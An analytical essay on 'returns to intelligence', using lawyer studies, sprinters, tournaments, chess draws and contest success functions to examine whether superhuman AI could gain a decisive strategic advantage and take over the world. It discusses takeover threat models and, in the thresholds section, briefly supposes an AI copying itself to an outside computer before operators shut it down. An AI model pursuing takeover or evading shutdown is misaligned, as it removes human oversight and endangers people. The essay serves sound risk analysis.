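# Returns to intelligence: what they mean, how they are measured, and which measure bears on decisive power

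## What "returns to intelligence" means and why it matters for AI risk

Returns to intelligence are how much an outcome changes when an agent's cognitive ability changes and certain other factors, which the speaker must specify, stay the same. The agent can be a person, a firm, an army or an AI system, and the outcome can be anything from the verdict in a lawsuit to control of a state. Economists already talk about returns to land or labour, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed extending this usage to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024).

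Returns to intelligence matter for AI risk because of a well-known argument that an AI that thinks much better than people do could, if it tried, take control from them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagines a new country of 50 million AI workers in a data centre, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman. If this country chose to, Amodei thinks, it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", by military means or through influence. Lacking bodies would not stop it, since it could take over existing robots or build new ones, and people could act on its behalf, as many already do for someone they have never met.

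Others expect extra intelligence to add little to power. The economics writer Noah Smith collects several versions of this view on the blog Noahpinion. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI ability, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder: once the ball is nearly a sphere, more work barely changes it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance affects events such as elections so much that trained people already forecast them about as well as anyone could. Clifford Sosin adds that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but does not produce new facts. These writers doubt that being smarter than the smartest people brings much advantage, but none of them denies that AI is useful, and Smith expects large economic gains from it.

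### Decisive strategic advantage

The usual definition of "taking control" is gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An agent has this when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Mateusz's essay on AI arms races).

Under Bostrom's definition, whether an agent has a decisive strategic advantage depends on the world around it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also distinguishes domination from destruction. An AI that could destroy civilisation and itself would be catastrophic even without a decisive strategic advantage, so a low estimate of the chance of domination does not show that AI is safe.

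Domination is hard to achieve, and it can't be inferred from a comparison of strength. Mateusz observes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the political results it wanted. These wars are weaker evidence of the difficulty than they seem, because the invasion of Iraq did bring down a government, and in all three wars the United States limited what it was willing to spend and whom it was willing to kill. Mateusz's own standard is the power to impose one's values at an acceptable moral cost, and an AI without moral scruples would have an easier task.

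KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that all the copies of an AI program could together outproduce humanity without any single agent gaining a decisive advantage, because different owners would direct different copies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a section to the guide, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

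Much policy depends on who is right. As Mateusz reconstructs it, the case for a national race to build advanced AI assumes that the winner gets a decisive advantage over its rivals. If AI gives the winner a smaller lead, both sides may end the race better armed but less safe, in something like the nuclear stand-off.

### From investment to capability, and from capability to outcomes

Arguments about very capable AI often conflate two relationships. The first, between investment and capability, is how much smarter a system becomes when its makers add computing power, data or research effort. The second, between capability and outcomes, is how much more the system achieves in the world once it is smarter. "Returns to intelligence" refers to the second. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which belong to the first.

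Either relationship can be strong while the other is weak. In noughts and crosses, capability is easy to achieve, since a programmer can write a perfect player in an afternoon. But two competent players always draw, so the perfect player gains nothing against a careful opponent. By contrast, two drug companies racing for one patent may each have to spend ten times as much on research staff to become slightly better at picking molecules, yet a slight edge could decide who files first. Evidence that better AI is getting more expensive or cheaper therefore doesn't establish what better AI can do to its opponents.

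The two are linked when the outcome is AI research itself. A smarter system produces better research, which produces a smarter system, so the gain from one round becomes the investment for the next. This loop increases capability, but we still need to work out what that capability achieves against armies, markets and governments.

Recent experience shows why it helps to distinguish the two. Smith's Noahpinion essay compares an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian Conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, with employment figures that have barely moved and productivity growth that is decent but unremarkable. Investment has clearly increased capability, but why the economy has changed so little is a separate question. Smith reports two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions, which would delay the gains. Chollet conjectures that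 the limit lies in intelligence itself, which would cap them. A few years of national statistics are consistent with either explanation. Those statistics also measure how an economy full of cooperating institutions absorbs a new tool, which is different from how well an agent trying to seize power would do.

### Four choices in any claim about returns

Anyone who says that returns to intelligence are high or low has made four choices, usually without stating them:

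- which outcome counts;
- on what scale to count capability;
- whether the claim concerns the next step up or the whole range;
- what stays fixed, including opponents, resources, tools and time.

A lawsuit illustrates all four. Someone with a claim against a neighbour might want to know how much a better lawyer would help. Figures exist for the simplest version of that question, which compares having a lawyer with having none. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) reproduces results from a study of civil claims that went to arbitration in Pittsburgh over debts, injuries, broken contracts and damaged property. The percentages are the share of the claim that the arbitrators awarded to the plaintiff, the party who sues.

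| | Plaintiff has no lawyer | Plaintiff has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant has no lawyer | 60% | 82% |
| Defendant has a lawyer | 24% | 65% |

How much a plaintiff gains from hiring a lawyer depends on whether the defendant has one and whether that stays fixed. If the defendant has no lawyer and never gets one, hiring a lawyer raises the plaintiff's award from 60% of the claim to 82%, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the defendant already has one, the award rises from 24% to 65%, a gain of 41 points. If neither side starts with a lawyer and the defendant responds to the plaintiff's hire by hiring one too, the award rises from 60% to 65%, a gain of only 5 points.

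Opponents do respond when they have time. Ashenfelter and colleagues also studied 814 wage disputes between New Jersey towns and their public-safety workers, mostly police, in which an arbitrator had to pick one side's offer outright. The unions won 59% of cases when neither side had a lawyer, 81% when only the union had one, and 55% when both did. The 55% and 59% rates are statistically indistinguishable. Lawyers became nearly universal over the years, so the large advantage was available only to a side whose opponent had not yet hired one. Ashenfelter and colleagues also reason that a lawyer adds more with every month and every hearing, so time matters within a single case too.

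The return also depends on which outcome is measured. The Pittsburgh figures are shares of a claim before fees, and a plaintiff's lawyer in the United States traditionally takes a third of the award. After that fee, a client facing a defendant without a lawyer keeps about 55% of the claim, less than the 60% the client would have collected alone. Against a defendant with a lawyer, the client keeps about 43%, well above the 24% the client would have collected alone. Measured by the money the client keeps, the return to hiring a lawyer is negative in the top row of the table and strongly positive in the bottom row.

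The New Jersey figures, by contrast, are chances of winning, which do not measure how much the winner gets. Ashenfelter and colleagues value a permanent 1% pay rise at perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer. If the two sides' offers differ by the same percentage in each case, the same increase in the chance of winning is worth a hundred times as much money to a force of 1,000 officers as to a force of 10.

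The scale is harder to see in these data because they include only two levels of capability, lawyer and no lawyer. Suppose a client can choose among lawyers who charge $100, $200 and $400 an hour, and that the chance of winning is 50%, 60% and 70% respectively. Returns shrink when measured in dollars, because the first 10 percentage points cost an extra $100 an hour and the next 10 cost an extra $200. But each doubling of the fee adds the same 10 points, so returns are constant on that scale. Ranking the lawyers by reputation or years in practice could produce another curve from the same results.

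The size of the returns depends on whether we measure the next step in skill or the whole range. Suppose the plaintiff whose opponent has no lawyer would secure 82% of the claim with an ordinary lawyer and 84% with the finest advocate in the city. One friend says that a better lawyer is hardly worth having, and another says that legal skill makes an enormous difference. They agree on the facts, but the first is comparing the ordinary lawyer with the finest, a gain of 2 points, and the second is comparing the finest with no lawyer at all, a gain of 24.

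The real figures may overstate how much lawyers help, because the lawyers were not assigned at random and may turn down weak cases. This is less of a problem in the wage disputes, where a lawyer can improve a weak case by talking the client into a more reasonable offer. Ashenfelter and colleagues also cite a few field studies that did randomise access to a lawyer. These tend to find a benefit, though it was modest in one study of appeals to state administrative judges. The exact size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but in both the Pittsburgh and the New Jersey data it depends heavily on whether the opponent also hires a lawyer. This is the part of the example that applies most directly to AI, because what a smarter system could do to its opponents depends heavily on what those opponents have by then.

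### What counts as intelligence

For questions about power, the useful sense of "intelligence" is an agent's ability to find actions that achieve its goals across many kinds of problem. Yudkowsky uses a similar notion, "efficient cross-domain optimization". A system like Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else, doesn't qualify because it isn't cross-domain. Money, weapons and legal authority are not intelligence in this sense, although an intelligent agent may be good at getting them.

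To study the returns to intelligence, we have to measure capability on something other than the outcome in dispute, as a client judges a lawyer by past cases before the present one comes to court. If we define intelligence as effectiveness and infer how smart an agent is from how often it succeeds, more intelligence will always lead to more success by definition.

Speed and number of copies can also count either as part of intelligence or as separate resources. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists them separately when he describes powerful AI. He uses "pure intelligence" to mean being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and adds that the same system works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. The "country of geniuses" that he thinks would have a high chance of conquest has all three attributes. In his Noahpinion essay, Smith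 instead limits the question of diminishing returns to raw intelligence, the quality of a single mind's thinking. He treats copying, speed and the capacity to handle huge amounts of data as reasons why machines could transform the economy even if raw intelligence can improve little further.

A million copies of an AI that reasons exactly as well as a good human strategist, but ten times as fast, do roughly ten million person-years of thinking in a calendar year. If speed and numbers count as intelligence, this system has a vast advantage over the strategist. If only quality of thought counts, it has no advantage in intelligence, and whatever it achieves is a return to something else. Chollet could therefore be right that minds are already near the limit on quality of thought, and Amodei could also be right that AI could amount to a "country of geniuses".

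In a lawsuit, a firm that puts fifty junior lawyers on the case can read a million documents before the hearing, which no lone advocate can do, however brilliant. Most people would credit the firm's larger staff rather than call it fifty times more intelligent. Running more copies of an AI takes more chips and electricity, so an estimate of returns that counts copies as intelligence includes gains that a less intelligent rival could also have achieved by buying more data centres.

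## Winning against an opponent versus achieving more

A better lawyer can have very different effects on a client's chance of winning a lawsuit and on the money it brings in. Claims about AI have the same ambiguity, because they can refer to win probability or to absolute payoff. *Win probability* is the chance, from 0 to 1, that one side beats a given opponent in a given contest, so it depends on the opponent. *Absolute payoff* is how much an agent achieves, measured without reference to a rival, in a unit that suits the task, such as patients cured, dollars earned or tonnes of steel made. Greater intelligence can raise either one a great deal while barely changing the other.

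### A race and a cure

Suppose two sprinters run 100 metres in 9.8 and 9.9 seconds on average, a difference of about 1%. How often the faster one wins depends on how much their times vary from race to race. Assume that both runners' times follow bell curves with the same standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) and vary independently. The gap between their times then has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of either runner's times.

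Suppose one sprinter is faster than another by 0.1 seconds on average. If each runner's times have a standard deviation of 0.02 seconds, the average gap is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the gap, and the faster sprinter wins about 99.98% of races. If each runner's standard deviation is 0.2 seconds, the same average gap is only about a third of the standard deviation of the gap, and the faster sprinter wins about 64%. If they were carrying messages, the faster one would deliver a tenth of a second sooner on average in both cases, which hardly anyone would pay for. So a trivial absolute advantage can make victory nearly certain or only somewhat more likely than a coin toss, depending on how large the advantage is compared with the random variation in the runners' times.

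*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that extra computing power improves AI models less and less, so that even companies whose computing grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capability. A small advantage could still decide contests in which luck plays a small part, such as the race with the 0.02-second spread. But if the faster sprinter's lead in that race shrank tenfold, to a hundredth of a second, the chance of winning would fall from 99.98% to 64%. Contests between AI systems would therefore eventually become more even if the systems became similar in ability. How soon that would happen depends on how much luck the contests involve, which can't be determined from a forecast about computing power.

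For the reverse case, suppose that a new drug raises the cure rate for a deadly infection from 50% to 90%, and that two hostile countries both have it. In each country, 400 more of every 1,000 patients survive. The absolute payoff is large, but if the infection is equally common in both countries, the drug makes neither more likely to win a war. If only one country had the drug while the infection spread through both armies, that country would gain a military edge, because 900 of every 1,000 of its sick soldiers would recover, compared with 500 of every 1,000 on the other side.

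Arguments for high returns to intelligence often use both measures. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that small advantages on a task can have large consequences, particularly in competition. One of Branwen's examples is a horse that wins by a fraction of a second, which concerns win probability. Another is an investor who beats the market by 1% a year, which concerns absolute payoff. At 8% a year instead of 7%, $1 billion grows over 30 years to about $10.1 billion instead of $7.6 billion, and the investor doesn't have to beat any particular rival to earn the difference.

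Branwen also mentions a shipping company that cuts the last 1–2% of waste from its routes. How much the company gains depends on what its rivals do. If it spends $97 for every $100 it takes in, a 2% cut in costs raises its profit from $3 to about $5. But if every competitor makes the same cut, competition will probably lower prices until customers get most of the saving. The economy still uses less fuel, which is an absolute gain, but no company has gained on the others.

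### Headroom in contests

AI can do a task far better than people only if the task leaves room for improvement above the human level. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls this room headroom and guesses that there is a lot of it overall, though she considers the question open. Some tasks have little headroom. People already solve Rubik's cubes about as reliably as anything could. A fork is perhaps 95% as good as a fork can be, so a brilliant designer can't double its value. Weather is chaotic, so AI probably can't forecast it much further ahead than people do.

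Grace lists competitive tasks among those with a lot of headroom. When the value of a performance depends on beating an opponent, improvement doesn't run into the usual diminishing returns, provided that the opponent stays in the contest and wins back each lost advantage. But she adds that such tasks have very little headroom in another sense. If the contest is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gains equal the other's losses, the total value stays the same however well both sides play. Whether headroom looks high or low therefore "depends on what we are asking exactly". On her account, AI systems can probably beat people in such a contest, but they can't get more out of it than people ever got.

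Her condition that the opponent keeps competing is essential, as the sprinters show. Suppose the slower runner never improves and times vary by 0.2 seconds. The first tenth of a second of lead raises the faster runner's chance of winning from 50% to 64%, and further tenths raise it to 76%, 86%, 92% and 96%. These returns diminish unless the rival also trains and closes the gap each time, which makes the next tenth worth 14 percentage points again. But diminishing returns don't help a rival who never improves, since they set in because the stronger side is already winning almost every time.

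The zero-sum half of Grace's argument also needs a qualification. A fixed total limits what all sides can have together, but one side can still take what the others have. If two countries each control half of a valley and one conquers the other, the winner's share doubles and the loser has nothing, even though the valley is no bigger. An AI that seized control of existing farms, factories and armies would likewise gain a great deal without creating anything.

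Grace sketches a world in which competition cancels out most of the benefit of AI. Superb virtual prosecutors face superb virtual defence lawyers, and verdicts don't change. Much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance to advertising. The New Jersey wage disputes followed this pattern, with unions winning about as often when both sides had lawyers as when neither did. The sketch assumes that both sides get the new ability at roughly the same time, so it fits rival firms buying similar AI systems better than it fits an AI whose human opponents have no comparable system they can trust.

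### Tournaments and superstars

Economists worked out much of this distinction while studying pay. A firm can pay workers for each unit they produce (a piece rate), which rewards absolute payoff. It can also hold a tournament, in which the best performer gets a large prize fixed in advance and the others get a smaller one, regardless of the margin of victory.

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) uses this idea to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though nobody's skill triples in a day. The president's salary is the prize in a years-long contest among vice-presidents, and the prospect of winning it makes them more productive throughout their careers.

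In Lazear and Rosen's model, two workers choose how much to invest in their skills before they compete. Each worker's output is skill plus luck, and the one with the higher output wins the larger of two prizes. Each worker invests until the cost of a little more skill equals the difference between the prizes multiplied by the resulting increase in the chance of winning. The same increase in that chance is worth more when the difference between the prizes is larger.

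Suppose the president earns $3 million and a vice-president $1 million. Training that raises one candidate's chance of promotion from 50% to 64% is worth 14% of the $2 million difference, or $280,000, to that candidate. But the rival has the same incentive. If both take the training, each is back at 50% and expects no more money than before. The company now has two better managers, though, so the skill has an absolute payoff even when it leaves both candidates' chances unchanged. Lazear and Rosen show that, when workers don't mind risk, a competitive market sets the prizes so that workers invest as much as they would under piece rates, which is the efficient amount.

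Lazear and Rosen find that such contests are workable only when chance is a significant factor. When luck matters very little, a tiny lead in skill almost guarantees victory, so each worker wants to invest slightly more than the other, until the prize no longer covers the cost and giving up is better. No pair of investments is then stable. When luck matters more, a small lead only slightly raises the chance of winning, and both workers can settle on a moderate investment.

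Sherwin Rosen also published a theory of superstars in 1981, which explains how a small difference in talent can produce a huge difference in income without any fixed prize. This can happen because customers don't regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and because some technologies let a single performer serve a vast audience at little extra cost. Suppose everyone in a village of 200 people slightly prefers one singer to another, and each will buy one $10 recording. The better singer takes in $2,000 and the other nothing. If the same recordings go on sale to a million people with the same tastes, the better singer takes in $10 million, which is 5,000 times as much for the same difference in talent.

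The singer's income greatly overstates what the extra talent adds for listeners. If the million listeners each value the better recording at only 50 cents more than the other, they gain $500,000 in total from having the better singer, a twentieth of what that singer earns. The rest is money that would otherwise have gone to the rival. AI software partly fits Rosen's conditions, because a company can offer the same model to millions of customers, although each use still takes computing power. The model that customers rank first could therefore earn far more than the one they rank second while being only slightly more useful. High revenue for the best AI would be poor evidence that its extra intelligence achieves much or that it could defeat its rivals in another kind of contest.

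### Draws as a ceiling on winning

More skill can stop improving a player's results even against an opponent who keeps competing. In noughts and crosses, for example, competent players always draw. Chess is much more complicated but seems to have a similar limit, since most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero play itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. They repeated this for nine variants of the rules. Longer thinking produced more draws under every set of rules. In ordinary chess, it also reduced the advantage of moving first. White's expected score, which counts a win as one point and a draw as half, fell from 51.8% to 50.8%. In the variant where pawns could advance two squares from anywhere on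 the board, White still scored 54.0% at one minute per move. Because both sides were equally skilled, these games don't measure how often a stronger player beats a weaker one, but the rise in draws suggests that better play leaves fewer mistakes to exploit.

Competitions between different programs show a similar pattern. TCEC, a long-running championship for chess engines, found that closely matched top programs draw about 90% of their games when they have plenty of time and start from balanced positions. Its organisers therefore choose openings that favour one side and have each program play both sides. They point out that if 95 games of a 100-game final were draws, the champion might have won by three games to two, which could easily be luck. Programs that differ more in strength still produce many decisive games, especially with shorter time limits.

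*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games end in draws in many correspondence chess tournaments, where players have days for a move and consult engines. Nickel helped prepare a 78-game tournament to test a new scoring system that divides the points for a draw unequally when one side has more material left on the board. Under this system, differences in skill too small to produce wins might still affect the scores. Whether skill has reached its ceiling therefore depends partly on which results are counted.

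In a game that perfect play would draw, a player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake, so the weaker player's error rate limits how often the stronger player can win. Suppose the weaker player makes a losing mistake in 10% of games and plays well enough to draw the rest. A stronger player who punishes every such mistake wins 10% of the time and has an expected score of 55%, counting a draw as half a win. With more skill, the stronger player can raise these figures only by steering the game into positions where the weaker player makes losing mistakes more often.

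Human players are far from good enough for that limit to protect them. Branwen notes that even grandmasters make mistakes constantly, and compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with Komodo, the highest-rated engine of 2016. Their ratings imply that Komodo would score about 94% of the points. Treating this as a 94% chance of winning each game, *Complexity no Bar to AI* calculates that Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Some of those points would come from draws, but Komodo would still win almost every match. If it won 88% of games, drew 12% and lost none, it would fail to win a match only when all five games were drawn, about once in 40,000 matches.

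No one has shown that the weaker side in politics or war has a strategy that guarantees a draw. Nuclear deterrence may come closest, since a country that can retaliate after any attack can make conquest unattractive without being as clever as its enemy. But deterrence works only while the weapons survive and their owners remain willing and able to use them. Unlike chess players, both sides can also invent new moves, so an opponent who can't win within the existing rules may look for a way around them.

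### Thresholds and costly victories

Some outcomes involve no opponent but still depend on crossing a threshold. For example, a village might need 1,000 tonnes of grain to survive the winter, with harvests that vary around their average with a standard deviation of 50 tonnes. If better farming raises the average harvest from 700 to 900 tonnes, the chance of survival rises from almost zero to about 2%. Another 200 tonnes raises it to about 98%, and a further 200 adds only the last 2 percentage points. All three improvements add the same amount of grain, but the second accounts for nearly all the increase in the chance of survival.

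How much extra ability helps therefore depends on how close the agent already is to the line. An AI that needs to copy itself to an outside computer before its operators shut it down gains little from a cleverer plan if its present plan is almost sure to work, or if every plan it could devise is almost sure to fail. The mathematics resembles that of a contest. Lazear and Rosen find that paying a worker more for exceeding a fixed standard creates the same incentives as paying them more for beating another worker. The important difference is that any number of people can pass a fixed standard. Two villages can both survive the winter, but two candidates can't both become president.

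Rivals can also spend more between them than the prize is worth. Suppose two equally matched firms compete for a contract worth $10 million. If each spends $4 million on its bid, each gains $1 million on average, because half of $10 million is $5 million. If each spends $6 million to gain an edge that the other cancels, each loses $1 million on average. The firm that gets the contract is still $4 million better off, but the two firms together have spent $12 million to win $10 million. In Lazear and Rosen's model of the labour market, competition between employers limits this waste, because a firm whose prizes push workers to invest too much will lose them to a firm with a smaller gap between its prizes. This limit doesn't apply to rival states, because no employer sets their prizes.

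In high-speed share trading, tiny advantages in speed decide who wins. When the price of an investment moves on one exchange, a related investment elsewhere may keep its old price for an instant, and the first trader to notice can profit from the difference. According to a Richmond Fed summary of research by Budish, Cramton and Shim, the median length of such opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011 as traders became much faster, but the profit available from them stayed constant.

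Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used exchange records that include failed attempts to trade, so they could identify the losers of each race to trade first as well as the winners. For shares in Britain's FTSE 100 index, they found about one race per minute for each share, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest step by which a price can move, but races are so frequent that they estimate the total at stake at around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Much of that money comes from other investors. They estimate that redesigning markets to eliminate the races would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to be able to trade at once, by 17%. If every trading firm doubled its speed, the total at stake would stay about the same, and the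 firms would have to pay for new equipment.

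## How an advantage in capability becomes odds of victory

How many races a trading firm wins depends on its rivals' speed as well as its own. Economists describe situations like this with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the two sides' inputs into each side's chance of winning. The inputs can be money, soldiers, hours of work or computing power. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, compares these formulas to the production functions that relate a factory's output to its labour and machines. In a contest, however, the output is a probability, and each side's input reduces the other side's output. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) points out that the result can also represent a share of a prize. The same formulas can therefore describe an arbitrator who divides a sum of money between two parties.

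### The ratio form

The most common contest success function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study companies that spend money to win favours from governments:

p1 = C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

Here C1 and C2 are the two sides' inputs, p1 is side 1's chance of winning, and m is the decisiveness exponent. Side 1's odds of winning are (C1/C2)^m. If side 1 has twice side 2's input and m is 3, its odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or an 89% chance of winning. The table shows the stronger side's chance of winning for other values.

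| Advantage in input | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 51% | 52% | 57% | 72% |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

When m is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of input is a ticket. Some real contests work this way. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which firms run experiments, each equally likely to produce the best idea, and the firm with the best idea gets a patent. If a firm runs 200 of 300 experiments, it has a two-thirds chance of winning. These odds depend on all the experiments being equally promising, so they would understate the chances of a firm whose researchers were better at choosing which experiments to run.

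If m is 1 or less, returns to input diminish throughout. For example, if m = 1 and the rival has 100 units, a side's first 100 units raise its chance of winning from 0 to 50%, the next 100 add 17 percentage points, and the next 100 add 8. If m is more than 1, returns increase at first and then diminish. Hirshleifer shows that they start to diminish when the chance of winning reaches (m − 1)/2m. For m = 3, that chance is one third, which a side reaches with 79% of its rival's input. For m = 10, it is 45%, which a side reaches with 98% of its rival's input.

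Under the ratio form, an AI already ahead of its opponents would therefore gain less and less from each further improvement, whatever the value of m. But this doesn't show whether an AI with a 2-to-1 advantage would win 59% of the time or 99.9%.

### Lanchester's case

As m increases without limit, even the smallest advantage makes victory certain. Hirshleifer identifies this limit with the equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. In the best-known version, each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If 1,000 soldiers fight 900 equally good ones to the end, the larger army always wins, with about 436 survivors. This is called the square law because the difference between the squares of the two armies' sizes stays constant during the battle. The square determines how many soldiers survive and doesn't mean that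 m is 2.

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, warns that Lanchester's equations don't prove that the larger side always wins. The equations approximate a random process, and do so well only when the armies are large and not too evenly matched. If 10 soldiers fight 9, a few lucky shots can decide the result, so a finite m describes the contest better.

### The difference form

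Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two inputs instead of their ratio:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C2 − C1)))

The constant k plays a similar role to m, and exp is the exponential function. If k is 0.04, a lead of 10 units gives a 60% chance of winning, a lead of 50 gives 88%, and a lead of 100 gives 98%, whether the rival has 100 units or 10,000. Returns increase until the sides are equal and diminish after that. Hirshleifer thought this suited warfare, where an army gains most by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger.

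In the ratio form, a side that contributes nothing loses everything to any opponent who contributes anything. In the difference form with k = 0.04, that side still has a 12% chance of winning, or gets 12% of the prize, against an opponent who contributes 50 units. Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to apply on an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and their weapons keep working. He expects the difference form to apply where the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted.

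Hwang compares the forms with three battles: 2 soldiers against 1, 1,001 against 1,000, and 2,000 against 1,000. Under the difference form, the first two battles have the same odds, since the larger side has one extra soldier in each. Under the ratio form, the first and third have the same odds. The difference form looks wrong, because one extra soldier surely matters less in an army of a thousand. But the ratio form may also be wrong, if large armies can use a numerical advantage in ways that two people can't.

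### The same formula on two scales

The ratio form is the difference form with inputs measured on a logarithmic scale. Since C^m equals exp(m ln C), where ln is the natural logarithm, the ratio form can also be written as

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(m(ln C2 − ln C1)))

The ratio form is the difference form with ln C in place of C and m in place of k. Suppose two analysts study the same lawsuits, in which the odds follow the ratio form with m = 0.5. They agree on every litigant's chance of winning, but the analyst who measures spending in dollars finds that returns diminish from the first dollar, while the one who uses the logarithm of dollars finds that they increase until the two sides spend equally.

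Choosing between the forms therefore partly means choosing a scale. Once the unit is fixed, the two forms give different predictions. If both armies double in size, the odds stay the same under the ratio form but become more lopsided under the difference form.

The Elo rating system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, is an example of both forms at once. To derive its usual formula, give each player a strength C and assume that the ratio form holds with m = 1. Then define the player's rating R as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of C, so that a player with ten times the strength has 400 more points. Substituting ratings for strengths gives

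p1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((R2 − R1)/400))

This is the difference form with k equal to ln 10 divided by 400, or about 0.0058. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of these predictions, so it makes no sense to call a player rated 3,000 twice as good as one rated 1,500. If each doubling of a program's computing power adds the same number of points, its results follow the ratio form in computing power, and m depends on how many points each doubling adds.

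Elo's formula predicts a player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, not the chance of winning. A player with a 100-point lead might win 64 games out of 100 and lose 36, or win 28, draw 72 and lose none. Both records give a score of 64%, but the chance of winning a given game is 64% in the first case and 28% in the second.

Other contest success functions allow for draws. Jia and colleagues review one that adds a constant to the bottom of the fraction, which acts as the strength of a third contestant, Nature, whose wins count as draws. If m is 1 and the constant is 100, two players with strengths of 100 draw a third of their games, while two players with strengths of 1,000 draw about 5%. Chess shows the opposite pattern, since AlphaZero drew more often against itself when it had longer to think. In another version they review, equally matched players draw equally often at every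 level of strength, which doesn't fit chess either. A formula fitted to weak players' draws could therefore be badly wrong about how often strong players draw.

### Luck and the shape of the formula

Jia and colleagues sort the justifications for these formulas into four kinds. In *stochastic* derivations, each side's performance depends on its input and on luck, and the better performance wins. The two sprinters' race times work this way, and Lazear and Rosen's promotion contests have a similar structure. If luck is added to the input and follows a bell curve, as it does for the sprinters, the result is a formula economists call the probit. If the added luck follows a slightly different curve, the extreme value distribution, the result is exactly the difference form. The ratio form comes from multiplying the input by luck instead of adding it, and m is higher when luck varies less.

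The probit and the difference form make such similar predictions that researchers have struggled to tell them apart. Jia and colleagues cite a survey by Batchelder, which concluded that a reliable statistical test would need an unrealistic amount of data. In the sprinter example, where times had a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, a lead of 0.1 seconds gave the faster runner a 64% chance of winning. A difference form chosen to match that figure stays within 2 percentage points of the probit's predictions for every lead up to 0.5 seconds.

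The two formulas give very different odds when one side is much stronger. If one sprinter is a full second faster on average, the slower one wins about one race in 5,000 under the bell curve and about one in 300 under the difference form. We can't tell which is right using data from fairly even contests, yet a contest between people and a far more capable AI could be extremely uneven. In that case, we could infer from the contests we can observe that the AI was the favourite, but not how often it would lose.

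*Optimal-design* derivations apply when somebody chooses the rules. Dasgupta and Nti found that an organiser who wants to maximise contestants' total effort should choose the raffle, at least among rules with diminishing returns. Nti found that it can help to favour the contestant who has less to gain, because otherwise that contestant may be discouraged, leaving the other with little reason to work hard. Nobody designs the rules of a war to make both sides fight as hard as possible, so these results give no reason to expect wars to follow the same formula.

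Derivations from *microfoundations* start with the process that decides the winner. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2015) models two parties that spend money looking for evidence to persuade a judge or some other audience. Spending more increases a party's chance of finding favourable evidence. In the simplest case, each party starts with a 50% chance of winning, and this changes in proportion to the difference between the parties' chances of finding evidence. If one party is sure to find evidence, the other is sure to find none, and the evidence is strong enough to add 40 percentage points, the first party wins 90% of the time. More money or skill at finding evidence cannot raise that figure, because it is limited by how far the evidence can move the audience. Even a vastly superior AI might therefore face a ceiling below certainty in a contest of persuasion,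 unless it could find stronger evidence or influence the audience in some other way.

### Skaperdas's axioms and where they fail

*Axiomatic* derivations start with general properties that a contest ought to have and work out which formulas have them. The best-known is by Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*. As Hwang lists them, his five axioms are:

- each side's chance is a proper probability, and the chances add up to 1;
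- more input raises a side's own chance and lowers its rivals' chances;
- only the inputs matter, so two sides that swap inputs also swap chances;
- contests among some of the contestants follow the same kind of rule as the full contest;
- the result of a contest between two sides doesn't depend on the inputs of anyone who isn't taking part.

Together, these axioms imply that each side's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all the scores, where the score is some increasing function of the side's input. If the chances must also stay the same when every side's input is multiplied by the same number, the formula has to take the ratio form. If they must instead stay the same when the same amount is added to every input, it has to take the difference form.

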